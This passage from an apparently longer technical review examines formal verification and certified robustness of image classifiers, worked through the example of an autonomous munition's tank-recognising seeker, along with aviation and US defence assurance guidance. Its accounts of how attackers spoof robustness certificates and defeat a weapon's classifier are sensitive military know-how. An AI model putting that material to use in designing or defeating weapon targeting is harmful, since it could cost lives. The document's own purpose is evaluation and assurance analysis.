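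*h* ≥ 0,  *h* ≥ *x*,  *h* ≤ *M*·*b*,  *h* ≤ *x* + *M*(1 − *b*).

The inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly, because setting *b* to 1 forces *h* to equal *x* and setting *b* to 0 forces *h* to be zero.

Both methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property if the computer's arithmetic is exact. They are also complete, meaning that they can prove or disprove every property given enough time. That time can be very long. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

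Their own solver, Reluplex, is often much faster than the worst case because it postpones the guessing. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the mismatch, and considers the two modes separately only after five repairs to the same ReLU. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about small networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds, while the best of the others solved three. On harder questions, considering both modes for about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

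### Bounding the output

Faster methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that is certain to contain the network's output. If even the worst value in that range gives the right answer, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the range may include values the network cannot produce.

A small network shows how they work. It takes one number, *x*, and has two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, both equal to ReLU(*x*). Its output is *y* = *h*₁ − 0.8*h*₂, and a positive *y* means "tank". The clean input is *x* = 1, which gives *y* = 0.2. The attacker may change *x* by up to 0.2, so *x* lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

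Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. Both hidden units lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest possible output combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂:

*y* ≥ 0.8 − 0.8 × 1.2 = −0.16.

This bound does not prove that *y* is positive. It is valid but pessimistic, since it allows *h*₁ to be 0.8 while *h*₂ is 1.2, although the two units are always equal. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

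Linear bounds avoid the problem by expressing each unit in terms of the input. Here *x* is always positive, so both ReLUs are active and both units equal *x*. Substituting this into the output gives

*y* = *x* − 0.8*x* = 0.2*x* ≥ 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The output is positive for every permitted input, and the network has its certificate.

The calculation was exact only because no ReLU changed mode within the range. Suppose the attacker may change *x* by up to 2, so that *x* runs from −1 to 3, and the evaluator wants to prove that *y* never falls below −0.1. The graph of the ReLU now bends inside the range, and no straight line matches it. A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line joins the graph's endpoints, which gives *h* ≤ 0.75*x* + 0.75. The lower line can be *h* ≥ *αx* for any slope *α* between 0 and 1. The worst case for *y* uses the lower line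 for *h*₁ and the upper line for *h*₂:

*y* ≥ *αx* − 0.8(0.75*x* + 0.75) = (*α* − 0.6)*x* − 0.6.

The bound depends heavily on the slope *α*. With *α* = 0 it falls to −2.4 at *x* = 3, which is no better than the interval bound. With *α* = 1 it falls to −1.0 at *x* = −1. The best choice is *α* = 0.6, which gives −0.6 for every *x*. That is still too low to prove the property, although the true minimum of *y* is zero.

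### Splitting into cases

The evaluator can close this gap by splitting one ReLU into its two modes. If the ReLU behind *h*₁ is active, *x* lies between 0 and 3. The ReLU behind *h*₂ must then be active too, so *y* = 0.2*x*, which is never negative. If the ReLU behind *h*₁ is inactive, *x* lies between −1 and 0, both units are zero, and *y* = 0. In both cases *y* stays above −0.1, which proves the property. A single split determined the modes of both ReLUs because they share an input. Similar dependencies explain why Reluplex needed to split so few ReLUs.

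Branch and bound repeats this procedure on a large network. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem, and if they are too loose, it splits a ReLU and computes bounds for each case. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

The best-known program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its developers describe how it combines these techniques in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the competition in which it took first place. The program uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds and adjusts the slopes, the α in its name, by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as it can. The β refers to a second set of adjustable numbers, which bring the conditions from each split into the same calculation,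 so the program does not have to call a slower general-purpose solver for every case.

It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but not for the relaxed one. In the small example, adding the inequality *h*₂ ≤ *h*₁ gives *y* ≥ *h*₁ − 0.8*h*₁ = 0.2*h*₁ ≥ 0, which proves the property without any split. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can combine its bounds with a mixed-integer solver. It can also handle transformers and several kinds of unit other than ReLUs.

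An evaluator can run such a program on an ordinary network without asking the contractor to redesign it, but the program may not finish in time on a network as large as a seeker's.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Branch and bound has to be run again for every image. The alternative is to design the network so that each answer comes with a valid radius. This approach uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Let *m* be the margin by which the score for "tank" exceeds the score for "truck", and let *K* be the Lipschitz constant of that difference in the L2 norm. A change of size *r* can reduce the margin by at most *K* × *r*, so "tank" stays ahead of "truck" as long as *r* is below *m*/*K*. The evaluator does the same for the other classes and takes the smallest radius.

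In the toy network, the margin was 0.4 and the Lipschitz constant is the L2 norm of the weights, 0.224. Dividing the margin by the constant gives 1.79, the same radius as before. For a larger example, suppose the seeker's whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The difference between two of its scores can then change by at most √2 times the size of the attack. If "tank" scores 2.1 and the runner-up scores 0.7, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or 0.99. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network, one subtraction and one division.

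A good value for *K* is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high. For example, suppose a layer takes two numbers, leaves the first alone and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink every change to a tenth of its size. The certified radius would be ten times smaller than it should be. Over dozens of layers, errors like this can make the radius too small to be useful.

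*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, describes an architecture that avoids most of this waste. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. A stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants.

Earlier methods kept the matrices orthogonal during training by rebuilding them from other parameters at every step, which took a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with a few terms of a series. After each pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

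A vision network must also combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Most do this with convolutions, which take weighted sums of neighbouring values and weaken some patterns. *LipNeXt* includes a proof that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of an image's features) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. The network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, dropped from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

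The architecture also replaces the ReLU, which erases all differences between negative inputs. The replacement takes the absolute value in three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so it never magnifies a difference.

The largest ImageNet models have two billion parameters. Researchers who study Lipschitz networks usually test L2 radii in multiples of 36/255, or about 0.14. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker could change one pixel of the seeker's image by 36 grey levels, or every pixel by about a sixth of a level.

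| *LipNeXt* accuracy (%) | Parameters | No attack | Radius 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | not given |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | not given |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | not given |
| ImageNet, trained for the small radius | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given | not given | not given |
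| ImageNet, trained for the large radius | 2 billion | 41.0 | not given | not given | not given | 22.4 |

The 22.4 per cent certified at radius 1.0 is a large improvement on the previous best Lipschitz network in the comparison, which certified 14.2 per cent of ImageNet images. The gain at the small radius is less impressive, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, had already reached 40.7 per cent. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth beyond 64 layers brought no further gain.

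Deterministic certificates still come with a large loss of accuracy. At the same radius of 1.0, the smoothing method of Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3 per cent of photographs. On current ImageNet results, an authority that insists on a deterministic certificate at this radius would be choosing a network that misclassifies most photographs even without an attack.

The speed of Lipschitz certificates partly makes up for this. An evaluator could certify 50,000 test images instead of a few hundred, which would cut the sampling error in certified accuracy from about four percentage points to less than half a point. The munition could also check a certificate for each image in flight, without a vote over noisy copies. The rule that permits an engagement only at a radius of at least 1.0 would then need no allowance for false certificates. The munition would hold fire on most real tanks if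 the seeker's images were as hard as ImageNet's, but the seeker should do better because it has only four classes to tell apart.

Lipschitz certification also weakens the claim that deterministic methods can certify any network a contractor delivers. The contractor has to choose an architecture suited to it from the start, much as a contractor planning to use smoothing has to train the network on noisy images.

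### Requirements that cover whole regions

The strongest demonstration of deterministic verification so far comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table that needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

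Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because a fault could lie between the tested points. They used Reluplex to check ten requirements, each covering a whole region of the five-number input. One requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about three and a half degrees of dead ahead and coming almost straight on, with both aircraft flying fast. Reluplex took just under eight hours in total to prove this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied.

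Some checks did not end in a proof. The solver timed out on a requirement about strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. Another check produced a counterexample, an input on which the network contradicted the original table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and Katz and colleagues expected the developers to correct it by retraining. A third requirement failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are built to favour repeating the previous instruction. The proof attempt had exposed a mistake in the written requirement, which is a real benefit of formal methods, but it also shows that the value of a proof depends on whether the requirement is right.

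The problem defines the region in a requirement of this kind. A certificate around an image starts from one photograph, whereas the collision requirement covers every encounter that fits the description, including those no one has simulated. So for ACAS Xu, an authority doesn't have to assume that the test cases resemble the encounters the aircraft will meet.

Such a proof would be very useful for the seeker. It would show that the network returns "tank" for every image of a tank, under any light and from any side. But nobody can write down the set of all images of tanks. In ACAS Xu each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities, and the lookup table provides a reference answer for every situation. A single pixel in a thermal image does not indicate whether a tank is present, and no list of inequalities on 50,176 pixels separates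 tanks from trucks. Engineers train a network because they cannot write that rule, and verification would require the same rule as its specification.

Katz and colleagues also described a way to verify robustness without choosing particular test inputs. They place two copies of the network side by side and check whether any two nearby inputs can produce very different outputs. A proof would hold for every input, so nobody would need to define what counts as a tank. However, the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and the search covers the whole input space, so Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. The requirement would also be too strict for a classifier, which must change its answer somewhere between a tank and a truck.

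An engineer can describe sets of images that are broader than one photograph but narrower than all images of tanks. For example, if an enemy or the weather can make the whole image up to 40 per cent brighter or darker, one number, the brightness, generates every image in the set. A verifier can treat the brightness adjustment as an extra layer in front of the network and search over that number instead of 50,176 pixels. The same method works for other changes with a simple formula. A programme might even put a renderer in front of the network and verify over a vehicle's range and angle, but the proof would cover rendered tanks, and someone would have to show that real ones look the same to the camera.

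Smoothing can also certify such properties. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) reports using a form of it to reach 70.0 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet against any brightness change within 40 per cent. The ability to cover more than pixel noise is a very strong argument for deterministic verification of networks with a few physical inputs, but Li's result makes it a weaker argument for image networks than the ACAS Xu results suggest.

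### Formal methods in aviation

Testers of conventional aircraft software measure how much of the code their tests exercise and trace each piece of code to a requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics firm Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) explains why neither practice helps with a neural network. Tests can easily exercise all of a network's code without revealing unintended behaviour, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. A formal proof could partly compensate by ruling out a stated kind of misbehaviour.

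In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. They concluded that formal methods could help show that a learned model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour, all of which EASA asks for in its draft guidance. They did not recommend particular tools and judged that existing tools needed further development before they could handle larger models.

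*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) describes the verification of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a mistake does not immediately endanger a flight. The engineers wanted to prove properties over all inputs, such as stability when a measurement changes slightly. To make this feasible, they replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the points of the test dataset, and left for later work the question of how much this approximation loses. Even for a bearing monitor, the proofs were therefore around sampled points, as they are for images.

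Other firms have used verifiers in a similar way. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, analysed two Boeing networks and obtained either conditions for safe operation or counterexamples. Cofer describes another Boeing collision-avoidance network that Collins engineers checked with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The engineers confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. At the European defence and aerospace firm Thales, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to verify the local robustness of networks that detect faults on board satellites.

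Most of these networks process flight data or equipment measurements. According to Cofer, networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, provided that their developers follow a full assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Formal methods are one way to provide that justification. Cofer excludes images from this category and rates perception as the hardest function to verify, because the networks are so large and the requirements so difficult to state. A seeker is outside the category because it processes images, and its task is perception.

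European rules are still being written. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them under human oversight, so it seems to exclude anything comparable to a munition that homes on its own after launch. In November 2025 the agency began turning the guidance into regulation with a first proposal, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation.

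The comparison with accepted practice therefore gives the case some support, but less than advocates claim. DO-333 gives formal methods a recognised role for conventional software, where engineers write the requirements before the code. Even for such software, Collins Aerospace (2019) answered "maybe" when considering whether formal methods satisfy certification objectives, and expected them to replace only some testing. For learned components, regulators have encouraged research and demonstrations, and the bearing monitor is very different from a weapon's vision system.

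### The Senate committee's language

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has also endorsed formal methods, in its report on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2025). *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, quotes the relevant passage. The committee was worried about cyber threats to the Defense Department's systems, and noted that formal methods "establish mathematical guarantees in software code" and can prove that exploitable vulnerabilities are absent. It directed the secretary of defense to develop a strategy for moving formal methods from the research agency DARPA into production across the department.

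The committee was writing about software code and, more briefly, hardware. The quoted passage does not mention neural networks, so it gives supporters of neural network verification only limited evidence that Congress wants mathematical proof in weapons. A committee report also lacks the force of law. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees negotiated the final text from the two chambers' versions, and that President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025.

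In May 2026 the resulting strategy was still in preparation. Shull describes five proposed levels, from an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture to proofs that the software functions correctly and is secure against "well-defined threat models". A robustness certificate partly resembles the top level because it is a proof against a stated set of attacks. It cannot prove that a network that recognises tanks functions correctly, because no one has a specification of correct behaviour for such a network.

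The lower levels are also hard to apply to perception. The second calls for a description of all valid inputs at every interface, which helps with a file format or a radio message because the software can reject anything malformed. For the seeker, any array of 50,176 numbers between 0 and 1 is a valid image, including one an enemy has altered. Programmes could still use the ladder for the conventional software around the network, such as the code that reads the camera and passes the class to the guidance system. A defect in that code could invalidate the network's certificate, since the proof assumes that the network receives the image the camera recorded and that the guidance system receives the network's actual answer.

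## The case that certificates do not show security

Smoothing and deterministic verification both certify that the network's predicted class does not change within some distance of one image. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept that such certificates can be true but deny that they make a model secure. Three of the four authors are academics. The other, Paul Montague, works at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, which also funded the work. The objection comes partly from the kind of organisation that would advise on fielding a weapon like the thermal-seeker munition.

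Critics object to what a certificate measures, the lack of clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and the expectations that the word "guaranteed" creates in users.

### A distance, whatever the answer

A certificate rules out a change of class near an image, but it is calculated without using the true class, so attacked images can have certificates too. If an enemy alters a picture of a tank until the network returns "background", the answer will stay "background" for some distance around the altered picture, unless that picture lies exactly on the border between two classes. A good enough method will certify part of that distance. A certificate therefore cannot show whether an image is clean or manipulated, a problem Cullen and colleagues call "detection without distinction".

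Their simplest illustration is a classifier that ignores its input and gives one class a score of 0.75 on every image. If that score is the vote share in randomized smoothing and *σ* is 0.5, the standard formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34. The true distance to a change of class is infinite, because no change to the image can affect the output. A seeker built this way would label tanks, buses and empty fields "tank", with a valid certificate each time.

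A badly chosen summary figure can make a network that nobody would field look good. Many papers on randomized smoothing report the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily large average if the evaluator uses enough noisy copies of each image.

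The effect is large at ordinary settings. Suppose half the images in a test set show tanks, *σ* is 0.5, and each image is tested with 100,000 noisy copies. A network that always returns "tank" gets a radius of 1.91 on the tanks and zero on everything else, so its average is about 0.95. A second network that correctly classifies 90,000 copies of every image gets a radius of 0.63 on each, so its average is lower, even though the first network cannot tell tanks from other vehicles.

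Sun and colleagues also found that the training methods raised the average by improving results on easy images, while results on hard ones got worse. For a seeker, the hard images would presumably include distant and half-hidden vehicles, so a programme that chose its network by the average could end up with a worse weapon.

Certified accuracy is a better figure, but it can still mislead. The network that always returns "tank" scores 50 per cent at both radius 0.5 and radius 1.0, while the competent network falls from 100 per cent to zero. An authority that asks for certified accuracy separately for each class can avoid being misled, because the constant network scores zero on trucks and buses at every radius.

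### Wrong answers with large certificates

A small certified radius might still seem useful as a sign of attack. If an attacker has pushed an image only just over the border into the wrong class, its radius should be small, so the munition could treat any classification with a small radius as suspect.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can prevent certificates from flagging manipulated images. They altered images so that certified classifiers mislabelled them but still issued certificates, which they called spoofed certificates. The changes were larger than the certified radius, so the theorem still held. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the manipulated images had larger average certified radii than natural ones at all four noise levels tested. At a noise level of *σ* = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for manipulated images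 and 0.47 for natural ones.

The paper's ImageNet results are weaker than its summary suggests. The spoofed radii were slightly larger than the natural ones at the lowest noise level, but clearly smaller at the other two (0.38 against 0.61 when *σ* was 0.5), where an alarm for small radii would have had some value. However, the attack targeted only ten of the possible wrong classes for each image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

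Deterministic certificates had the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to have tight interval bounds. The certificates covered changes of up to 8 grey levels in every pixel value. About 33 per cent of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong class, while only 28 or 29 per cent of natural images received one for the right class.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, made the ImageNet attack much stronger, obtaining large spoofed radii with smaller changes to the image. In one of their examples, the original image had a radius of 0.40. The 2020 attack moved the image by 13.28 in the L2 norm to get a wrong certificate of 1.14, while the new attack moved it by 4 and got 1.23. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies, which can support a radius of at most 1.23 when *σ* =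 0.5. If the example used that noise level, every noisy copy voted for the wrong class, and no threshold on the radius could have caught the attack.

The most resistant defence they tested uses a diffusion model as a denoiser, much as Carlini and colleagues did. The attack still succeeded against it 30 to 100 per cent of the time at the lower noise level, depending on the size of the change. These rates may overstate how often certificates were spoofed. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, the formula in their appendix counts every image that the defence did not certify under its original label, which would include abstentions. They also describe the changes as imperceptible, but their user study only asked people which of two attacked images looked more natural. Whether people can see the changes matters less for a fire-and-forget munition, since nobody is looking at the image.

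An enemy can save a tank by making the seeker assign it any wrong class. To make the munition strike a bus, the enemy must make the seeker classify the bus as a tank, and Vo and colleagues found attacks that require a particular wrong class harder. In a small test on 20 images against three networks voting together with *σ* = 0.5, none of these attacks succeeded with a change of size 2, and 30 per cent succeeded with a change of size 10. With *σ* = 0.25, they report a success rate above 80 per cent.

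These results limit the protection given by the rule that lets the munition engage only on a certified "tank" with a radius of at least 1.0. With *σ* = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no image can receive a radius above 0.95, so the rule needs more noise, and the less alarming figures apply. Even then, the rule protects a bus only from an enemy whose changes are smaller than 1.0. A change of size 10, ten times that limit, alters each value by fewer than seven steps out of 256 when spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so an enemy who can alter the image directly could easily exceed the limit.

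Montague is also an author of this study, as is a second scientist from the Defence Science and Technology Group. The 2020 study came from the University of Maryland, so the basic finding does not depend on one research group.

### What labels add

In all these experiments, the attacker exploits a certificate for an image whose true class the system does not know. But certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images, so the objection about correctness is much weaker there. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which defends certification, proves separate theorems for certificates computed before fielding and those computed in use.

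Their theorem for labelled data has a short proof. Suppose the vehicle classifier is both correct and certified at radius *r* on 620 of 1,000 test images. If an enemy alters every image by up to *r*, by any method, the classifier's answers on those 620 cannot change, so its accuracy under attack is at least 62 per cent. The same holds for new images drawn in the same way, apart from sampling error. The proof also assumes that changes of that size do not alter the true class, which is a safe assumption for tanks and trucks at the radii that current methods can certify.

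On a test set with equal numbers of the four classes, a network that always returns "tank" has a certified accuracy of 25 per cent. That is also its accuracy under any attack, so it gains nothing from this theorem. Cullen and colleagues concede that an attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot make a network misclassify a certified image that it had classified correctly. Certified accuracy is therefore still a lower bound on accuracy against that attacker, despite their objection.

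Mangal and colleagues prove that an input certified in use "is not an adversarial example", assuming that the attacker's change was no larger than the certified radius. Attacks that spoof certificates make larger changes, so the theorem does not apply to them and does not contradict the case against certificates.

The munition cannot check the assumption because it has no access to the original image. The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether to assume a limited attacker. The answer depends on how well the norm describes real attacks.

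### Certificates as information for the enemy

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help an attacker. A certificate marks out a region that contains no successful attack, so an attacker who knows the region's radius can skip it. In an earlier study, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen, Liu and colleagues found that an attack using this information produced the smallest successful change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 per cent.

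The advantage is real, but those figures measure it imperfectly. On ImageNet with *σ* = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 63 per cent of images, compared with 82 per cent for a standard attack. The medians cover only successful attacks, so some of the reduction may come from the new attack failing on images that needed larger changes. All the successful changes also lay outside the certified regions, and on ImageNet they were typically more than twice as large as the certified radius.

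Cullen and colleagues advise developers to treat certificates and vote shares as highly confidential and release only the predicted class. This makes sense for an online service, where an attacker can submit thousands of images and read the replies. A munition gives the enemy no such replies, so the greater danger is that the enemy captures one and extracts the weights and the noise level. They could then compute as many certificates as they liked, even if the accreditation file stayed secret.

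The file would reveal little to an attacker if it contained only certified accuracy at a few radii, because the attack needs a certificate for each image it tries. There is a good case for classifying the results for individual images, and perhaps the required radius, which would reveal the size of attack the programme had planned for. These risks are not a reason to avoid computing certificates. Government testers could use the same attack, since the gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack shows how much of the network's robustness remains unknown.

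### The word "guarantee"

The remaining worry is about the people who read the certificate. Cullen and colleagues warn that what users expect of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and the earlier study argued that researchers underestimate how such language affects people outside the field. In an accreditation, the obvious danger is that a programme manager sees a mathematical guarantee of robustness and cuts back on testing with real attacks to save time.

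The American rules require evasion in live-fire tests but make adversarial attacks optional in tests of the model itself, so a manager under pressure to move faster could drop the optional tests without breaking any rule. Those tests would have covered the attacks that a certificate does not, including changes larger than the certified radius. The risk is greater because "certification" can also mean official approval, and a busy reader might mistake a certified network for an approved one.

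This is a prediction about how officials will behave, and experiments on image classifiers cannot confirm it. It seems plausible, but it would apply to any impressive evidence. A test team that sees no errors in 3,000 ordinary images could also become complacent, but that is not a reason to stop running ordinary tests. The better response is to require attack testing whether or not a certificate exists, and to state the norm, the radius and the certified accuracy wherever the word "guarantee" appears.

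### Whether partial protection is still protection

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues do not accept the argument that certified models can be treated as secure because a certificate stops some attacks, which is better than stopping none. They think that significant challenges remain before the methods can be deployed meaningfully, and that a user who expects too much from a guarantee may take risks that an unprotected user would avoid. The "yet" in the title leaves open the possibility that further research will meet these challenges.

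Their answer is a good argument against treating a large radius in the field as a sign that the class is correct. Used that way, a certificate can be worse than no certificate, because an enemy who can spoof it gets the operator to trust a wrong answer.

The argument works less well against certified accuracy. No amount of attack testing can establish that accuracy will stay at or above 62 per cent under every attack up to a given size, and that guarantee remains true even if a reader misunderstands it. Cullen's group itself, in its earlier study, treated the size of the certified region as a reliable proxy for the effort an attack requires and the chance of detecting it. If larger changes do require more effort from the enemy, forcing the enemy to make them is a form of protection.

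How much protection a certificate gives depends on how hard it is for the enemy to make larger changes, and the spoofing results suggest that someone who can alter pixels directly needs little extra effort to go from a change of 1 to a change of 4. The protection also reduces accuracy. The *LipNeXt* network trained for radius 1.0 correctly classified only 41 per cent of unattacked ImageNet photographs, and a weapon would suffer that kind of loss in every engagement, even when nobody attacks the seeker. A programme can find out whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy by attacking the certified network and an ordinary one with changes larger than the certified radius, and comparing how often each fails with and without the attack.

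## The case for certificates as conditional evidence

Cullen and colleagues object mainly to concluding that a model is secure because an image keeps its class within some radius. An accreditation authority can accept their warning and still use the certificate as evidence for one narrow claim, that the classifier's answer on a given image will stay the same if the enemy's change lies within a stated set. The authority should look elsewhere for evidence that the enemy's changes will lie within that set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which proposes a way to compute fewer certificates, describes certification in similar terms, as replacing empirical evaluation with "a formal implication".

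### How an assurance argument works

Engineers who must justify a critical system often write an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects them, and the doubts that could defeat it. For example, the claim might be that a munition's battery will power the seeker for the whole flight. The evidence is that 200 batteries, chilled to the lowest permitted temperature, all lasted at least 70 seconds, while the longest flight takes 40. The reasoning is that these batteries came from the normal production line, so the ones in service should last about as long. One doubt is that batteries weaken after years in storage. The engineers can test old batteries or limit the claim to munitions less than five years old.

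No single test can support a claim as broad as "this weapon is fit for service", so engineers divide it into subclaims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this method and calls doubts about such an argument "defeaters". For machine-learning components, it recommends the framework in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021).

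Under AMLAS, every safety requirement must be verified by testing, formal verification or both. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-detection network in an emergency braking system, argues from test results that its requirements are met.

Engineers who use a formal proof must also justify in writing why the property they proved is a fair translation of the requirement, and show that the mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings. The first task is harder for the seeker. The requirement might be that an enemy cannot make the munition mistake a bus for a tank, while the proved property is that the network's output class stays the same under small changes to an array of numbers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, suggests that attempting a proof is worthwhile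 even if it produces nothing usable, because building a formal model makes engineers explore the problem.

### Formal evidence in US defence writing

American defence writers have adopted the assurance case more readily than formal evidence about neural networks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process built around such cases. Kapusta, Jin and their colleagues work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their top-level claim is that a system operating "within its defined scope" will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They ask for red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy, and for robustness testing against adversarial inputs, but leave the choice of methods to the developer.

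They mention neither robustness certificates nor formal verification, and they write that for complex models there is "typically no formal theory to guarantee behavior". This is true of a network's behaviour as a whole, but it is too sweeping for the narrower question of whether a class can change within a given radius, which Cohen and colleagues answer with their theorem.

The fullest official treatment is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It treats machine-learning models as subject to verification, validation and accreditation under Instruction 5000.61, though the instruction's wording does not clearly support so broad a reading. It also states that the military departments had published no procedures for doing this. The guidebook defines robustness as worst-case performance, rather than average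 or peak performance, and counts it as a key part of accrediting a model. It calls for evaluators to identify any vulnerability to adversarial inputs as well, and a certificate is relevant both to this task and to assessing robustness.

The same guidebook says that formal methods, where they apply, give more confidence than any testing can, and that a proof can remove the need for some tests. It describes solvers of the kind used in deterministic verification and cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a 10,000-neuron network in 2018. But it concludes that applying formal methods to machine learning "remains largely a research area". Its chapter on formal methods does not mention randomized smoothing, but smoothing would probably qualify, because the guidebook's definition of a formal method allows a basis in probability and statistics.

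Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented the guidebook *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* at a webinar for CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. They list robustness to adversarial inputs among the properties that testers might define and then verify formally. The tools they name include SPIN, Coq and Astrée, which are general tools for checking software designs, mathematical proofs and program code. They name no neural-network verifier such as Marabou or α,β-CROWN, so a test team that followed the slide would not learn which programs can verify a network. They leave open whether anyone can characterise a network's worst-case performance well enough to support accreditation. A second edition of the guidebook, which they announced at the webinar, will cover formal methods in more detail.

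The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook comes closest to the middle position. It describes formal verification as "contributing evidence" to be combined with test results in a larger assurance case, and warns that the method is expensive, scales poorly and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. In its advice on adversarial testing, it also warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. Neither discussion mentions robustness certificates.

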